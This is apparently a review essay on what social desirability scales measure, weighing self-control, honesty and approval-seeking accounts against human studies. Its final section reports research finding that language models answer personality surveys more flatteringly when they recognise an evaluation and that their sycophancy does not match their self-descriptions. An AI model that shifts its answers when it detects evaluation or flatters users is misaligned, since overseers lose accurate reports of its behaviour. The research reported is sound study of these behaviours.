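|---|---|---|---|---|
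| Need for approval | Tries hard to please | Tries less | Agrees if that will please | Is upset and tries to win people back |
| Defensiveness | Is guarded and cautious | Still avoids unwelcome facts about themselves | Agrees to escape criticism | Denies being hurt |
| Self-control | Is at their most controlled | Is less controlled | Stays calm and adapts if that seems appropriate | Copes well |
| Honesty and humility | Is honest and modest | Behaves the same way | Reports what they see | No clear prediction |

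Most of the accounts predict that high scorers will behave well in public, so watching one behave well at a party is little help in deciding which account is right.

### The case for self-control

Uziel reported that impression management scores correlated .54 to .60 with self-control questionnaires, so the two shared between 29% and 36% of their variation. This is a strong relation, but both measures are self-reports, and someone who claims never to swear may also claim to resist temptation, whether or not either claim is true.

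A later result makes these correlations less convincing. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2023), in *Impression management in daily life*, found that self-deceptive enhancement correlated even more strongly with a self-control questionnaire than impression management did. In an earlier study, however, people who knew high scorers on self-deceptive enhancement had not confirmed these scorers' self-control. A scale can therefore correlate highly with a self-control questionnaire even when other people see no sign of self-control in its high scorers.

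Life outcomes are harder to exaggerate. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite a study of women's college yearbook pictures and later lives, in which women with higher impression management scores were more likely to marry and stay married. Other studies link high scores to religiosity and social integration. A marriage may last because someone controls their temper, because they badly want their partner's good opinion, or because they would be ashamed to divorce.

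High scorers are also somewhat more agreeable than other people, with a correlation of about .25. Agreeable people care about others' welfare, but Uziel and Schmidt-Barad argue that this concern is not a large part of impression management. On their account, high scorers want good relations with others and are not dominant, so they mainly adjust themselves to fit in instead of getting others to adapt to them.

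In 2008 Uziel and two colleagues presented research on roommates titled "Your social desirability is the cause of my personal unhappiness". Uziel's staff page at Bar-Ilan University lists it with a second presentation about a longitudinal study of dormitory roommates. The title suggests that living with a high scorer can be unpleasant, which fits poorly with the idea that the score reflects good social adjustment. Someone who is always controlled might be tiring to live with, and so might someone who constantly needs reassurance.

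High scorers do not make especially good first impressions either. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite a 1998 study by Paulhus in which people came to appreciate high scorers only gradually. That counts against the idea that high scorers are skilled at charming strangers, but they could still want approval and be slow to earn it.

### Four studies of people and their acquaintances

*Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception* (Uziel, 2014) reports four studies that compare impression management with self-deceptive enhancement.

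In the first, 99 people described both themselves and the person they would ideally like to be, knowing that their answers were not anonymous. High scorers on self-deceptive enhancement tended to describe the two in nearly the same way, in effect claiming to be close to perfect. High scorers on impression management were relatively humble, which is surprising for people with high scores on a "lie scale". However, most people approve of modesty, so a person who wanted the researcher's approval might deliberately leave a gap between their real and ideal selves.

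In the second study, 70 respondents were each paired with someone who knew them. Self-ratings and the other person's ratings agreed strongly for impression management but not for self-deceptive enhancement. In the third study, 182 people described themselves, and self-control was central to the self-descriptions of high scorers on both scales. In the fourth study, with 95 pairs, people who knew the respondents strongly confirmed the self-control only of those with high impression management scores.

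Like the spouse ratings, these results count against Paul but do little to distinguish Helen from Ruth. A friend can report only what a person does in front of friends or tells them about, so researchers need a different method to find out what Helen does alone.

### Self-control in company and alone

In an experience-sampling study, Uziel and Schmidt-Barad texted 154 students, 125 of them women, three times a day for ten days. In each reply, the students noted whether they were alone or with others and rated two statements from 1 to 5, "I am good at resisting temptation" and "I'm not easily discouraged". They answered 92% of the messages, producing 4,264 reports, and were with other people in about 63% of them.

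The researchers then estimated how much each trait predicted self-control in the two situations. In the table, a figure of .22 means that students who scored one point higher on the trait questionnaire reported .22 points more self-control.

| Trait | With others | Alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression management | .22 | .16 | .06 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | .47 | .45 | .02 |
| Self-control as a general trait | .45 | .42 | .03 |
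| Agreeableness | .44 | .42 | .02 |

Only the difference for impression management was significant. Students one standard deviation above the average on that scale reported .11 points more self-control with others than alone (95% confidence interval .06 to .17). For students one standard deviation below it, the difference was .02 (−.04 to .08).

The result fits Uziel's prediction, but the effect is small. A rise of .11 on a five-point scale would be hard to notice in daily life. The relation between impression management and self-control was almost three quarters as strong when students were alone as when they were with others. Most of the relation therefore does not depend on being with others, although some of it may come from a general habit of giving favorable answers.

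It is also uncertain whether impression management is unique in this respect. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad analyzed each trait separately and did not test whether the four effects differ. With one overlapping item removed from the general self-control questionnaire, the difference was .03 (standard error .03). Its confidence interval runs from about −.03 to .09, which includes the .06 found for impression management.

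The part of the effect that depends on company is still interesting, because a fixed habit like Paul's should affect reports equally whether or not anyone else is present. But it does not distinguish self-control from a need for approval. Helen would show the same pattern, since being watched gives her a reason to control herself.

Uziel and Schmidt-Barad acknowledge that "with others" covers very different situations, and that it would help to compare situations with more and less pressure to make a good impression. If high scorers control themselves to win approval, they should do so more with a new boss than with a stranger on a bus who takes no notice of them. If company in general prompts their self-control, the difference should be smaller.

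They also acknowledge that they relied on students' own reports of self-control. In earlier laboratory experiments, which measured behavior, high scorers showed more self-control, were more creative and did better on demanding tasks when another person was present than when they were alone. This is stronger evidence that the audience affects what high scorers do, though people also try harder when they want to impress someone.

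### Stress and rejection

Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite two studies, from 2002 and 2005, in which high scorers reacted more strongly than others to social presence. If high scorers were simply calm around other people, their bodies might be expected to react little. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad interpret the stronger reaction as responsiveness, because people have to notice that others are present before they can adapt to them. The defensiveness account can also explain it, if high scorers find an audience threatening, and the 2002 study, which recorded electrical activity in the brain, has "defensiveness" in its title.

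The 1979 study of repressors has the same ambiguity. A racing heart may mean that someone is hiding fear or that they are trying hard to do well, and heart rate alone does not distinguish the two.

Rejection might provide a clearer test, since a person who depends on approval should suffer when others withhold it. Blackhart, Eckel and Tice (2007), in *Salivary Cortisol in Response to Acute Social Rejection and Acceptance by Peers*, measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Participants rejected by their peers had significantly higher cortisol than both those who were accepted and a control group. Among the rejected participants, those who were highly defensive had significantly lower cortisol than those who were less defensive.

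Uziel and Schmidt-Barad count this as evidence that impression management buffers against social stress. Blackhart and colleagues had described the same people as defensive. On that view, the defenses worked, because someone who refuses to accept that their peers dislike them has less to be upset about. On the self-control account, high scorers understood the rejection and dealt with it calmly.

Researchers could test between the two explanations by asking participants later what their peers had said about them. People who coped through self-control should remember the comments accurately, while people who kept them out of awareness should forget them or remember them as kinder than they were. Researchers could also check whether the rejected participants then tried to win their peers over.

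The low cortisol does not fit a simple need for approval. If high scorers want approval more than other people do, rejection should frustrate them more. The theory could still hold if they expected to find approval elsewhere or did not care about these particular peers, but Crowne and Marlowe's original account gives no reason to expect either.

### Honesty and humility

de Vries, Zettler and Hilbig (2014), in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, based their explanation on the HEXACO model, which describes personality with six broad traits. Five of them resemble those in other personality questionnaires. The sixth is honesty-humility, and people who score high on it are sincere, fair and modest.

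Their main study included 1,106 students and friends, relatives or partners who knew them well. Self-ratings and other people's ratings correlated .45 for impression management and .34 for self-deceptive enhancement. Impression management was also related to conscientiousness and agreeableness, but honesty-humility was by far its best predictor, both in the students' own ratings and in other people's. Among 465 of the students, neither impression management nor honesty-humility was related to grades.

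Sampling error may explain the apparent conflict between the correlation of .34 for self-deceptive enhancement and Uziel's finding of strong agreement only for impression management. If the true correlation is .34, a sample of 70 pairs could easily produce anything from .11 to .53.

The honesty account reverses the old interpretation of lie scales, and it has an obvious difficulty. One of the impression management statements is "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". Almost everyone has broken a traffic law, so a scrupulously honest person ought to disagree. But honest people probably break fewer laws than others, and many may read "always" as "nearly always". They could then score higher than average without intending to mislead.

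Overlapping content may also explain part of the relation. Honesty questionnaires ask whether people would cheat or steal, and several impression management statements describe similar conduct. The two will correlate if they describe the same behavior. This would fit the honesty account, in which the scale measures such behavior, but it means the correlation is not independent evidence about motives.

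Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, also note that friends and partners may rate dishonesty less accurately than other traits, and that people usually choose informants who like them. Dishonest people try to hide their dishonesty from friends. An agreement of .45 still leaves about 80% of the variation in one rating unrelated to the other.

Zettler, Hilbig and colleagues (2015) tested behavior in *Dishonest responding or true virtue?*, and Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite their results as evidence that high scorers are trustworthy. Zettler and colleagues limited the claim to ordinary surveys where people have little to gain from lying. This limit matters because even honest applicants may give more favorable answers when a job depends on them.

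Older studies found that people with high Marlowe-Crowne scores would cheat to please an experimenter or to hide a failure, which an honest person should not do. The older studies used a different scale, however, and put participants under pressure. High scorers may be honest until honesty threatens their standing with others, which is roughly what we would expect from people who need approval.

### Trait and bias in the same score

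A scale can measure a real trait and exaggeration at the same time, though the accounts so far have treated high scorers as one kind of person. Connelly and Chang (2016) combined earlier studies to estimate both the trait and the exaggeration in *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*.

Connelly and Chang used ratings of several traits by several raters. If Ruth, her husband and her friends all describe her as calm, their agreement is evidence that she is calm. If Paul rates himself higher than his wife and friends do on calmness, diligence and kindness, the excess shared by his self-ratings is evidence of exaggeration. Connelly and Chang estimated how strongly social desirability scores reflected the traits raters agreed on and how strongly they reflected this shared excess.

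Social desirability scores partly reflected exaggeration, but conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness influenced them more strongly. People whose self-ratings were inflated also tended to perform worse. Exaggeration therefore does affect the usefulness of personality tests, even though earlier attempts to correct for it failed.

A made-up example shows how a correction can fail even when exaggeration makes self-ratings worse at predicting performance. Suppose that diligence correlates .30 with job performance and exaggeration correlates −.10 with it. Self-ratings combine diligence with half as much exaggeration, so they correlate only .22 with performance. Removing all the exaggeration would bring the correlation back to .30. But suppose the social desirability scale correlates .50 with diligence and .30 with exaggeration. Correcting for the scale then removes some of the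 diligence along with some of the exaggeration, and the correlation falls from .22 to .19.

Lanz and colleagues object that the meta-analysis covered only the BIDR and that its criterion was questionnaires filled in by other people, whose answers can be flattering too. They used economic games as their criterion instead.

Connelly and Chang's method also counts as a trait anything that other people can see. Like the spouse ratings, it cannot show whether a considerate person is acting that way in order to be liked.

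### From the BIDR to the Marlowe-Crowne scale

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the BIDR, and most of it from the impression management scale. Researchers disagree about how far it applies to the Marlowe-Crowne scale. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad group the Marlowe-Crowne scale with the impression management scale and two older lie scales. Lanz and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which the Marlowe-Crowne scale was partly related to both main dimensions of desirable responding, while impression management belonged mainly to one.

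This difference matters because the BIDR's two scales relate differently to behavior. De Beer, van der Vaart and Uziel (2024), in *Should Positive Psychology Researchers Control for Response Style?*, argue that researchers may need to control for self-deceptive enhancement in studies of engagement and performance at work. If the Marlowe-Crowne scale also measures some self-deceptive enhancement, a high score may reflect both qualities that friends would confirm and claims that they would not. In that case, someone with a high impression management score is more likely to be as well behaved as they say than someone with a high Marlowe-Crowne score.

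Perinelli tested a ten-item form of the Marlowe-Crowne scale on 2,648 Dutch adults, who answered it every year from 2019 to 2024. After correction for measurement error, scores from any two years correlated between .89 and .95, so people's rank changed very little over five years. This is a much better test of stability than Crowne and Marlowe's, which compared two sessions a month apart. However, a lasting habit of flattering oneself would produce the same result.

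Scores in this sample correlated −.48 with neuroticism, .30 with agreeableness and .29 with conscientiousness. The same three traits influenced scores in Connelly and Chang's meta-analysis, which suggests that this part of the BIDR evidence also applies here. Perinelli did not measure honesty-humility, so the results do not show whether de Vries and colleagues' main finding applies too.

Perinelli also found that people whose scores rose over the years were more satisfied with their jobs in 2024 (a standardized effect of .18, p = .026, among 981 people). Starting scores did not predict satisfaction. Perinelli interprets the rise as growing maturity and adaptation, in line with Uziel's theory. Some people may instead have gradually become more inclined to give positive answers about both themselves and their jobs. The analysis did not include job satisfaction in 2019, so we cannot tell whether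 satisfaction rose along with the scores.

### Wanting approval and being good at earning it

Uziel's account is closer to the approval motive than the change of name suggests. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad write that high scorers care about their social image, and that controlling themselves around other people helps them gain a reputation for being trustworthy and conscientious. They deny that high scorers want to impress people deceitfully, but Helen can win approval without deceiving anyone, by actually being patient.

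In *What do you want to hear?*, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used 13 samples to develop separate scales for social desirability as a lasting trait and for desirable answering in one particular survey. According to Perinelli, the four-item trait scale includes "I care about what other people think of me", and the survey scale includes "While responding to this survey, I ensured that my answers met others' expectations". Perinelli cites this work and Uziel's to support treating social desirability as a real trait. But Uziel says that the trait is not dependence on approval, while Alexander and colleagues measure it partly by asking people whether they care about others' opinions.

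A person can care a great deal about approval and be bad at getting it. They may talk too much, apologize constantly or misjudge what people like. Another person may be easy company without thinking much about others' opinions of them. The first person should score higher on a scale that measures the wish for approval, and the second on a scale that measures success in getting it. In the studies described here, researchers asked friends what respondents were like or watched how respondents behaved around others, but did not measure the wish and the success separately.

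Uziel and Roy Baumeister made a similar distinction for self-control, studying the desire for more of it apart from the ability. They concluded in 2017 that the desire can get in the way of self-control in demanding situations. A similar study of approval could ask participants directly how much they want it, and ask people who have recently met them how much they like the participants. Researchers could then check whether Marlowe-Crowne and impression management scores correlate more strongly with wanting approval or with being liked.

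Direct questions will miss people who are ashamed of wanting approval, so the experiment should also include a situation in which participants have to give something up to be liked. For example, they could learn that a group will think better of them if they give a wrong answer or turn down a reward that nobody else needs. People who are merely self-controlled have no particular reason to do either, and honest people have a reason not to give the wrong answer. People who need approval should be willing to do either if the group will know, but much less willing if it will not.

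## Scores compared with drug tests and economic games, 2012 to 2022

Self-descriptions and spouses' ratings can both be too flattering. A laboratory test avoids this problem because it can detect traces of cocaine in a person's hair even if the person denies using it.

High scorers on the Marlowe-Crowne scale report less drug use than other people, just as they report less drinking. They may be concealing their drug use, using fewer drugs, or both. If they conceal it, high scorers who test positive should deny use more often than others who test positive. If they use fewer drugs, they should test positive less often.

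In 1995 Yoshino and Kato used a blood test to check what alcoholics in outpatient treatment in Tokyo said about their drinking. They found no consistent relation between Marlowe-Crowne scores and false reports. But Johnson, Fendrich and Mackesy-Amiti (2012) point out in *An evaluation of the validity of the Crowne–Marlowe need for approval scale* that people in treatment may have been unusually willing to tell the truth.

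### Cocaine use in Chicago

Johnson and colleagues used a survey of 627 randomly selected Chicago residents aged 18 to 40. Interviewers visited the residents at home and had them answer questions about drugs on a laptop, followed by ten items from the Marlowe-Crowne scale. The interviewers asked for samples of hair, saliva and urine only after the drug questions, so nobody could adjust their answers to the tests. The researchers counted anyone with a positive result on any sample as having used cocaine in the past 90 days.

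| Laboratory result | Reported cocaine use | Denied cocaine use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 15 | 57 |
| Negative | 7 | 486 |

Four out of five people who tested positive had denied using cocaine. These under-reporters averaged 5.98 out of 10 on the scale, compared with 5.25 for people whose answers matched their tests, a significant difference. With each extra point on the scale, the odds of being an under-reporter were 1.18 times as high. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.) After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, and race or ethnicity, the figure fell to 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.23, which includes 1, the value for no relation. After adjustment, the scores did not predict cocaine use either.

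This does not rule out concealment. The ratio of 1.06 per point compounds to about 1.3 over five points on the scale, with an interval from about 0.6 to 2.8. High scorers could therefore be much more likely than low scorers to under-report, or somewhat less likely. The ten items also had an internal consistency of only .61, which would weaken any observed relation.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. Nearly all the people whose answers matched their tests were non-users, who had nothing to hide, so comparing them with under-reporters confuses using cocaine with lying about it. A fairer comparison is between users who denied it, who averaged 5.98, and users who admitted it, who averaged 5.40. The deniers scored higher, as expected if people with higher scores are more likely to conceal their use. But only 15 users admitted it, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from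 about −0.4 to 1.6 points. Johnson and colleagues tried to analyze users separately but could not get reliable estimates.

They also wrote that they could not use their data to test whether high scorers really use less cocaine, because most users had denied using it. This seems too cautious, since a drug test does not depend on what people admit. If high scorers used less cocaine, users should have scored lower than people with negative tests, but the reported averages imply that users scored about 5.9 and people with negative tests about 5.2.

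Adjusting for race may have removed some of the effect the researchers were looking for. African American respondents averaged 5.99 on the scale, compared with 4.56 for white respondents, and were also more likely to be under-reporters. Johnson and colleagues mention a theory that people with less social power put more effort into impression management, and add that members of minorities widely expect harsher punishment for drug offenses, which is a good reason to deny such offenses. If an unequal society leads some people both to describe themselves favorably and to hide drug use, adjusting for race removes part of a real connection between the two. However, fear of prosecution is a different motive from a need for approval.

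This is also a weak test of an approval motive, because respondents used a laptop and did not have to admit anything aloud to the interviewer. Johnson and colleagues called their findings inconclusive.

Asking people about their worries over a particular set of questions may reveal more about their answers than general scale items, such as whether they claim never to gossip. Johnson and Fendrich (2005), in *Modeling Sources of Self-Report Bias in a Survey of Drug use Epidemiology*, had already analyzed what appears to be the same survey. They used follow-up questions about respondents' social desirability concerns, and these concerns did predict under-reporting.

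### Generosity with money

Lanz and colleagues compared social desirability scores with behavior in economic games. In the dictator game, a researcher gives one player a sum, such as €10, and that player decides how much to share with another. The second player has to accept the decision and cannot reward or punish the first, so the gift is a fairly direct measure of generosity.

The meta-analysis covered six such games and 41 samples with a total of 8,980 people. After correction for the unreliability of the scales, social desirability scores correlated .04 with generosity (95% confidence interval .01 to .07). In the 13 samples that used the Marlowe-Crowne scale or a short form, the correlation was .03 (−.02 to .08). A correlation of .04 means the two measures share less than 0.2% of their variation.

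The scores correlate somewhat more strongly with what people say they do. Vesely and Klöckner (2020), in *Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research*, combined 27 correlations between social desirability scales and self-reported environmental behavior, such as recycling, and found an average of .13 after correcting for measurement error. The difference may arise because people give flattering answers on both questionnaires, although people who recycle are not necessarily generous with money.

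Lanz and colleagues argued that scores should correlate negatively with generosity if a scale measures bias, because high scorers would be claiming to be better than they are, and positively if it measures a desirable trait. Since the correlation was near zero, they concluded that the scales probably measure a mixture of the two, and recommended that researchers stop using them.

But people can exaggerate their generosity and still be more generous than others. Someone who gives €5 and claims to give €8 has exaggerated, but has still given more than someone who gives €1 and admits it. To see what bias does to the correlation, we can write:

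score = true generosity + bias + error

Suppose that generosity has a variance of 1, while bias and error each have a variance of 4. Error is unrelated to the other two, and *k* is the correlation between generosity and bias. Then:

correlation of score with generosity = (1 + 2*k*) / √(9 + 4*k*)

| Correlation between generosity and bias (*k*) | Correlation between score and generosity |
|---|---|
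| 0 | .33 |
| −.25 | .18 |
| −.50 | 0 |
| −.75 | −.20 |

Bias varies four times as much as generosity in this example, but the correlation is negative only if ungenerous people exaggerate much more than generous people do. Some difference of this kind is plausible because, as Lanz and colleagues note, a person who behaves as generously as possible has nothing left to exaggerate. But they give no reason to expect a difference large enough to make the correlation negative.

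If the score contained only bias and error, and *k* were 0, the correlation would be exactly 0. We made the same assumption about a pure measure of bias in the earlier example with spouses. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero from some scales that measure only exaggeration.

One decision in a game is also a crude measure of a person's general generosity. If the two correlated .30, the .33 in the table would shrink to .10 and the .18 to about .05. The observed .04 could therefore come from a scale that measures some generosity and a lot of bias.

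The result could also arise because the scales have little to do with generosity. Lanz and colleagues consider this unlikely, because generosity is socially desirable and some scales include statements about helping others. But few of the 33 Marlowe-Crowne statements are about giving anything up for someone else, and a person who dresses carefully and never loses their temper may be no more willing than others to give away €10.

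### Giving when someone will know

If high scorers need approval, they should give more when someone whose opinion they value will find out, but not necessarily in general. The average correlation across all games is weak evidence of whether they do.

Lanz and colleagues could make two rough comparisons. They found a correlation of .07 in games with hypothetical money and .02 in games with real money. Giving away imaginary money costs nothing, so it is an easy way to look generous, like a flattering answer on a questionnaire. The article's text reports nine hypothetical samples, but its list of studies marks 15. Averaging the listed correlations by sample size gives about .07 for those 15 samples and .01 for the samples with real money, so the discrepancy does not change the result. The higher correlation for hypothetical money suggests slight exaggeration, but Paul and Helen might both be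 generous with imaginary money.

They also compared online studies, which they regarded as more anonymous, with offline studies. The correlations were .02 and .04, and the difference was not significant. This is a weak test of whether an audience matters, because a laboratory can keep players' decisions secret from the experimenter, and an online player may still think a researcher will read their answers. The studies also differed in their games, scales and participants, and any of these differences could hide a small effect of being observed.

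Players paid real money in a laboratory may reveal how selfish they were when they collect it. For real-money games, the correlation was .04 offline and 0 online, a difference in the direction that a need for approval predicts. However, the researchers found no significant interaction between payment and setting.

Comparing the same people in two situations is more informative. Müller and Moshagen (2019), whose study Lanz and colleagues include, had participants play the dictator game with both hypothetical and real money. The difference between the two amounts they gave was related to their impression management scores, which suggests that high scorers overstated their generosity when no real money was involved. But high scorers also behaved less dishonestly in a cheating task, as they had in Zettler and colleagues' work. Apparently, the same people can be more honest than average about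 some things and exaggerate others.

Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, later found more cheating among high scorers. The 63 students earned a few cents for each success they reported in three tasks. In one task, they looked for differences between pairs of pictures, but half the pairs were identical. In the other two, they threw balls into a bucket and held a chin-up position while alone in a room with a hidden camera. Only eight students reported accurately in all three tasks.

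Students with higher scores on a 17-item social desirability scale exaggerated more (p = .018). A student one standard deviation above the average exaggerated about 0.2 standard deviations more than an average student. The scores did not significantly predict whether a student cheated at all. The sample was small and the researchers described the finding as exploratory, but it fits the older experiments in which high scorers cheated to hide a failure. A student who adds three hits to their total gains 15 cents and also looks like a better athlete. Paying everyone the same amount would help show whether the money or the wish to look better mattered.

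### Experiments that offer approval

In *Social desirability, approval and public good contribution*, Fleming and Zizzo (2011) varied approval directly. They used a game in which two players can each invest money for their common benefit, and half the participants received approval from the experimenter that depended on how much they invested. The highest investments came from participants with low social desirability scores who received approval. If the scores measure a need for approval, high scorers should have responded most.

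Denis, Pecheux and Warlop (2020), in *When public recognition inhibits prosocial behavior*, obtained the predicted result with a different questionnaire. They avoided the Marlowe-Crowne scale because they thought it might measure defensiveness, and used a revised version of the more direct Martin-Larsen scale. In their first experiment, 318 people recruited through Facebook could keep a €5 reward or donate it to charity. Some expected no thanks for donating, some a private email, and others a thank-you message on their Facebook page.

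| Thanks for donating | Donors with low need for approval | Donors with high need for approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 32 (19%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Private email | 6 of 30 (20%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Public message | 0 of 30 (0%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |

Need for approval had no significant effect by itself, but it strongly changed how people responded to public thanks. Looking only at the overall relation between scores and donations across conditions would have hidden most of this pattern. A meta-analysis of economic games could miss an approval motive in the same way.

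The groups were small, but a second experiment had a similar result with 306 people, who could donate €2 of their €5. Public thanks raised donations from 29% to 83% among people with a high need for approval and lowered them from 52% to 25% among people with a low need. When people could choose whether to receive the public message, 77% of those with a low need donated, and none of them asked for the message.

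These differences are very large for a personality questionnaire, and it would be useful to know whether other researchers can reproduce them. Repeating the experiment with the Marlowe-Crowne scale alongside the direct questions would also show whether people who score high on that scale respond to public thanks. Denis and colleagues suggest that the people who refused to donate publicly were trying to avoid disapproval, perhaps because they thought a public message would make them look boastful. Crowne came to believe that avoiding disapproval was a large part of what his scale measured, so some of its high scorers might also keep the €5.

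## What happens when language models answer the questions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of human writing and can fill in a questionnaire much as a person can. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) had several models rate 100 statements covering the "Big Five" personality traits on a scale from 1 to 5. They varied how many statements a model saw at once, from one to 20, and started a new conversation for each batch so that the model could not see earlier ones.

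People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four Big Five traits. As GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, received more questions in each batch, its answers moved in the preferred direction on all five traits.

| Trait | One statement at a time | 20 at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
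| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. An average person who moved that far would score higher than about 88% of other people. Salecha and colleagues compared the other models at one and ten statements, and the change ranged from 0.18 for Llama 2 to 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Larger and newer models changed more.

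Shuffling the order of the statements made little difference. Acquiescence may explain part of the change, but not most of it. To test for it, the researchers wrote one version in which agreeing always raised the trait score and another in which agreeing always lowered it. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.15 standard deviations on the first version and 0.54 on the second. If the effects of desirability and acquiescence add together, desirability accounts for the average of the two figures, about 0.85, while acquiescence raises the first figure and lowers the second by about 0.3.

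Salecha and colleagues argue that the models infer that someone is evaluating them. After seeing five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. This shows that the models could recognize the questionnaire when asked, but not that recognizing it changed their answers. A model that answers many statements together can also keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, which would strengthen any slight bias.

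When the researchers told GPT-4 outright that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers became more desirable even when it saw only one statement, so consistency cannot explain this result. The effect was about as large as that of showing five statements at once. GPT-4 may still have been imitating how people fill in personality surveys, since many people flatter themselves on them, and it could do that without aiming to make a good impression.

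### The Marlowe-Crowne statements

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models 30 tests, one of which used statements from the Marlowe-Crowne scale. They dropped 17 of the scale's 33 statements because these describe emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that do not apply to a language model. They presented the other 16 in two versions. In one they promised to keep the model's answer confidential, and in the other they said they would make it public and others could trace it back to the model.

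Their score measures the difference between a model's confidential and public answers. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model admitted to undesirable behavior in confidence and denied it in public. A model that claimed every virtue in both versions would score 0, although a person who claimed every virtue would get the highest possible Marlowe-Crowne score. The test is closer to Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers than to the Marlowe-Crowne scale.

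GPT-4o averaged 0.09, a slight shift toward desirable answers in public. This low figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o's answers may depend little on who reads them, or it may give the approved answer to most statements in both versions. The promise of confidentiality may also have little effect on a model, since the same user receives the answer either way.

### Indirect questions

Survey researchers often ask indirect questions to make it harder for people to flatter themselves, and several groups have tried this with newer models. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, made models choose between statements that sound equally good. They had two models rate each statement's desirability on a nine-point scale, much as Edwards's judges had done, and paired statements with nearly identical ratings. Nine models from the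 GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families then played 50 invented people with known personalities. They answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

When the models rated statements one by one, telling them to impress shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 changes were significant. With the matched pairs, only four of the 45 changes were significant. Less precise measurement may explain part of the drop, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Models can produce a flattering profile on request, as students can when researchers tell them to fake, but the experiment does not show how much models flatter themselves without being told to.

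Researchers can also ask a model what someone else would say. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models stand in for the respondents to an American election survey. Each model received 5,441 invented profiles, with details such as age, party and church attendance, and answered as each person would. Nine of the questions had a socially approved answer, such as favoring more government help with health insurance. All three models leaned further toward the approved answers than the real respondents did, by an average of 0.12 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

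Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, brought two of the three models closer to the real answers. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, a standard way to reassure people, did not help. With GPT-4.1-mini, it raised the average distance from the real answers from about 0.20 to 0.26. But the approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the models' lean toward it may be partly political. The models were predicting other people's opinions, which is different from presenting themselves favorably.

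A third indirect method uses short descriptions of invented people in which several details vary at random. People who rate whole descriptions may not notice that the survey is about prejudice, and earlier research suggests that they answer more frankly. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to eleven models and to about 500 people per survey. In one, respondents imagined being landlords and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing.

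People rated trans women 0.21 points lower and trans men 0.20 points lower than men who were not trans. The largest Llama model in the study gave similar ratings (0.18 and 0.21 points lower) before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. After post-training, it rated both groups 0.05 points higher than men who were not trans.

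Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger approved responses that models learn in post-training, so this method does not reduce desirability bias in models as it does in people. They support this with two other tests in which the models still showed stereotypes. But on one of them, the same Llama model scored only 1.4 for stereotypes about gender identity, compared with 32.1 for age. Post-training may have reduced some prejudices rather than only hiding them. The researchers did not train any models to test their explanation.

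In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write stories about ambiguous pictures instead of answering questions about themselves. The stories showed a good understanding of relationships but scored poorly on how the characters handled aggression. The researchers suggest that the models may have recognized a psychological test and avoided hostile themes, but a weak grasp of aggression would produce the same scores.

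### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Researchers can check a model's self-descriptions by comparing them with its behavior on tasks. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and five behavioral measures. One behavioral measure tested sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user appears to want at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to play an agreeable person greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

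*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for 25 models and four traits, even though the researchers based the behavioral scenarios on the questionnaire statements.

Part of the problem may be that broad traits predict particular actions weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions and attitudes, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The researchers varied the instructions and the randomness of the output, and correlated each model's answers with its behavior across 54 combinations of settings.

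| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |

Even within one conversation, the best Big Five trait for each of these behaviors correlated only .06 or .07 with it. The specific questions did much better, but when a model answers questions and then performs a task in the same conversation, its earlier answers can influence what it does. This influence seems to explain the whole relation for sycophancy. From one conversation to another, the models described their sycophancy fairly consistently (.59), but their descriptions were unrelated to their actual sycophancy (−.02).

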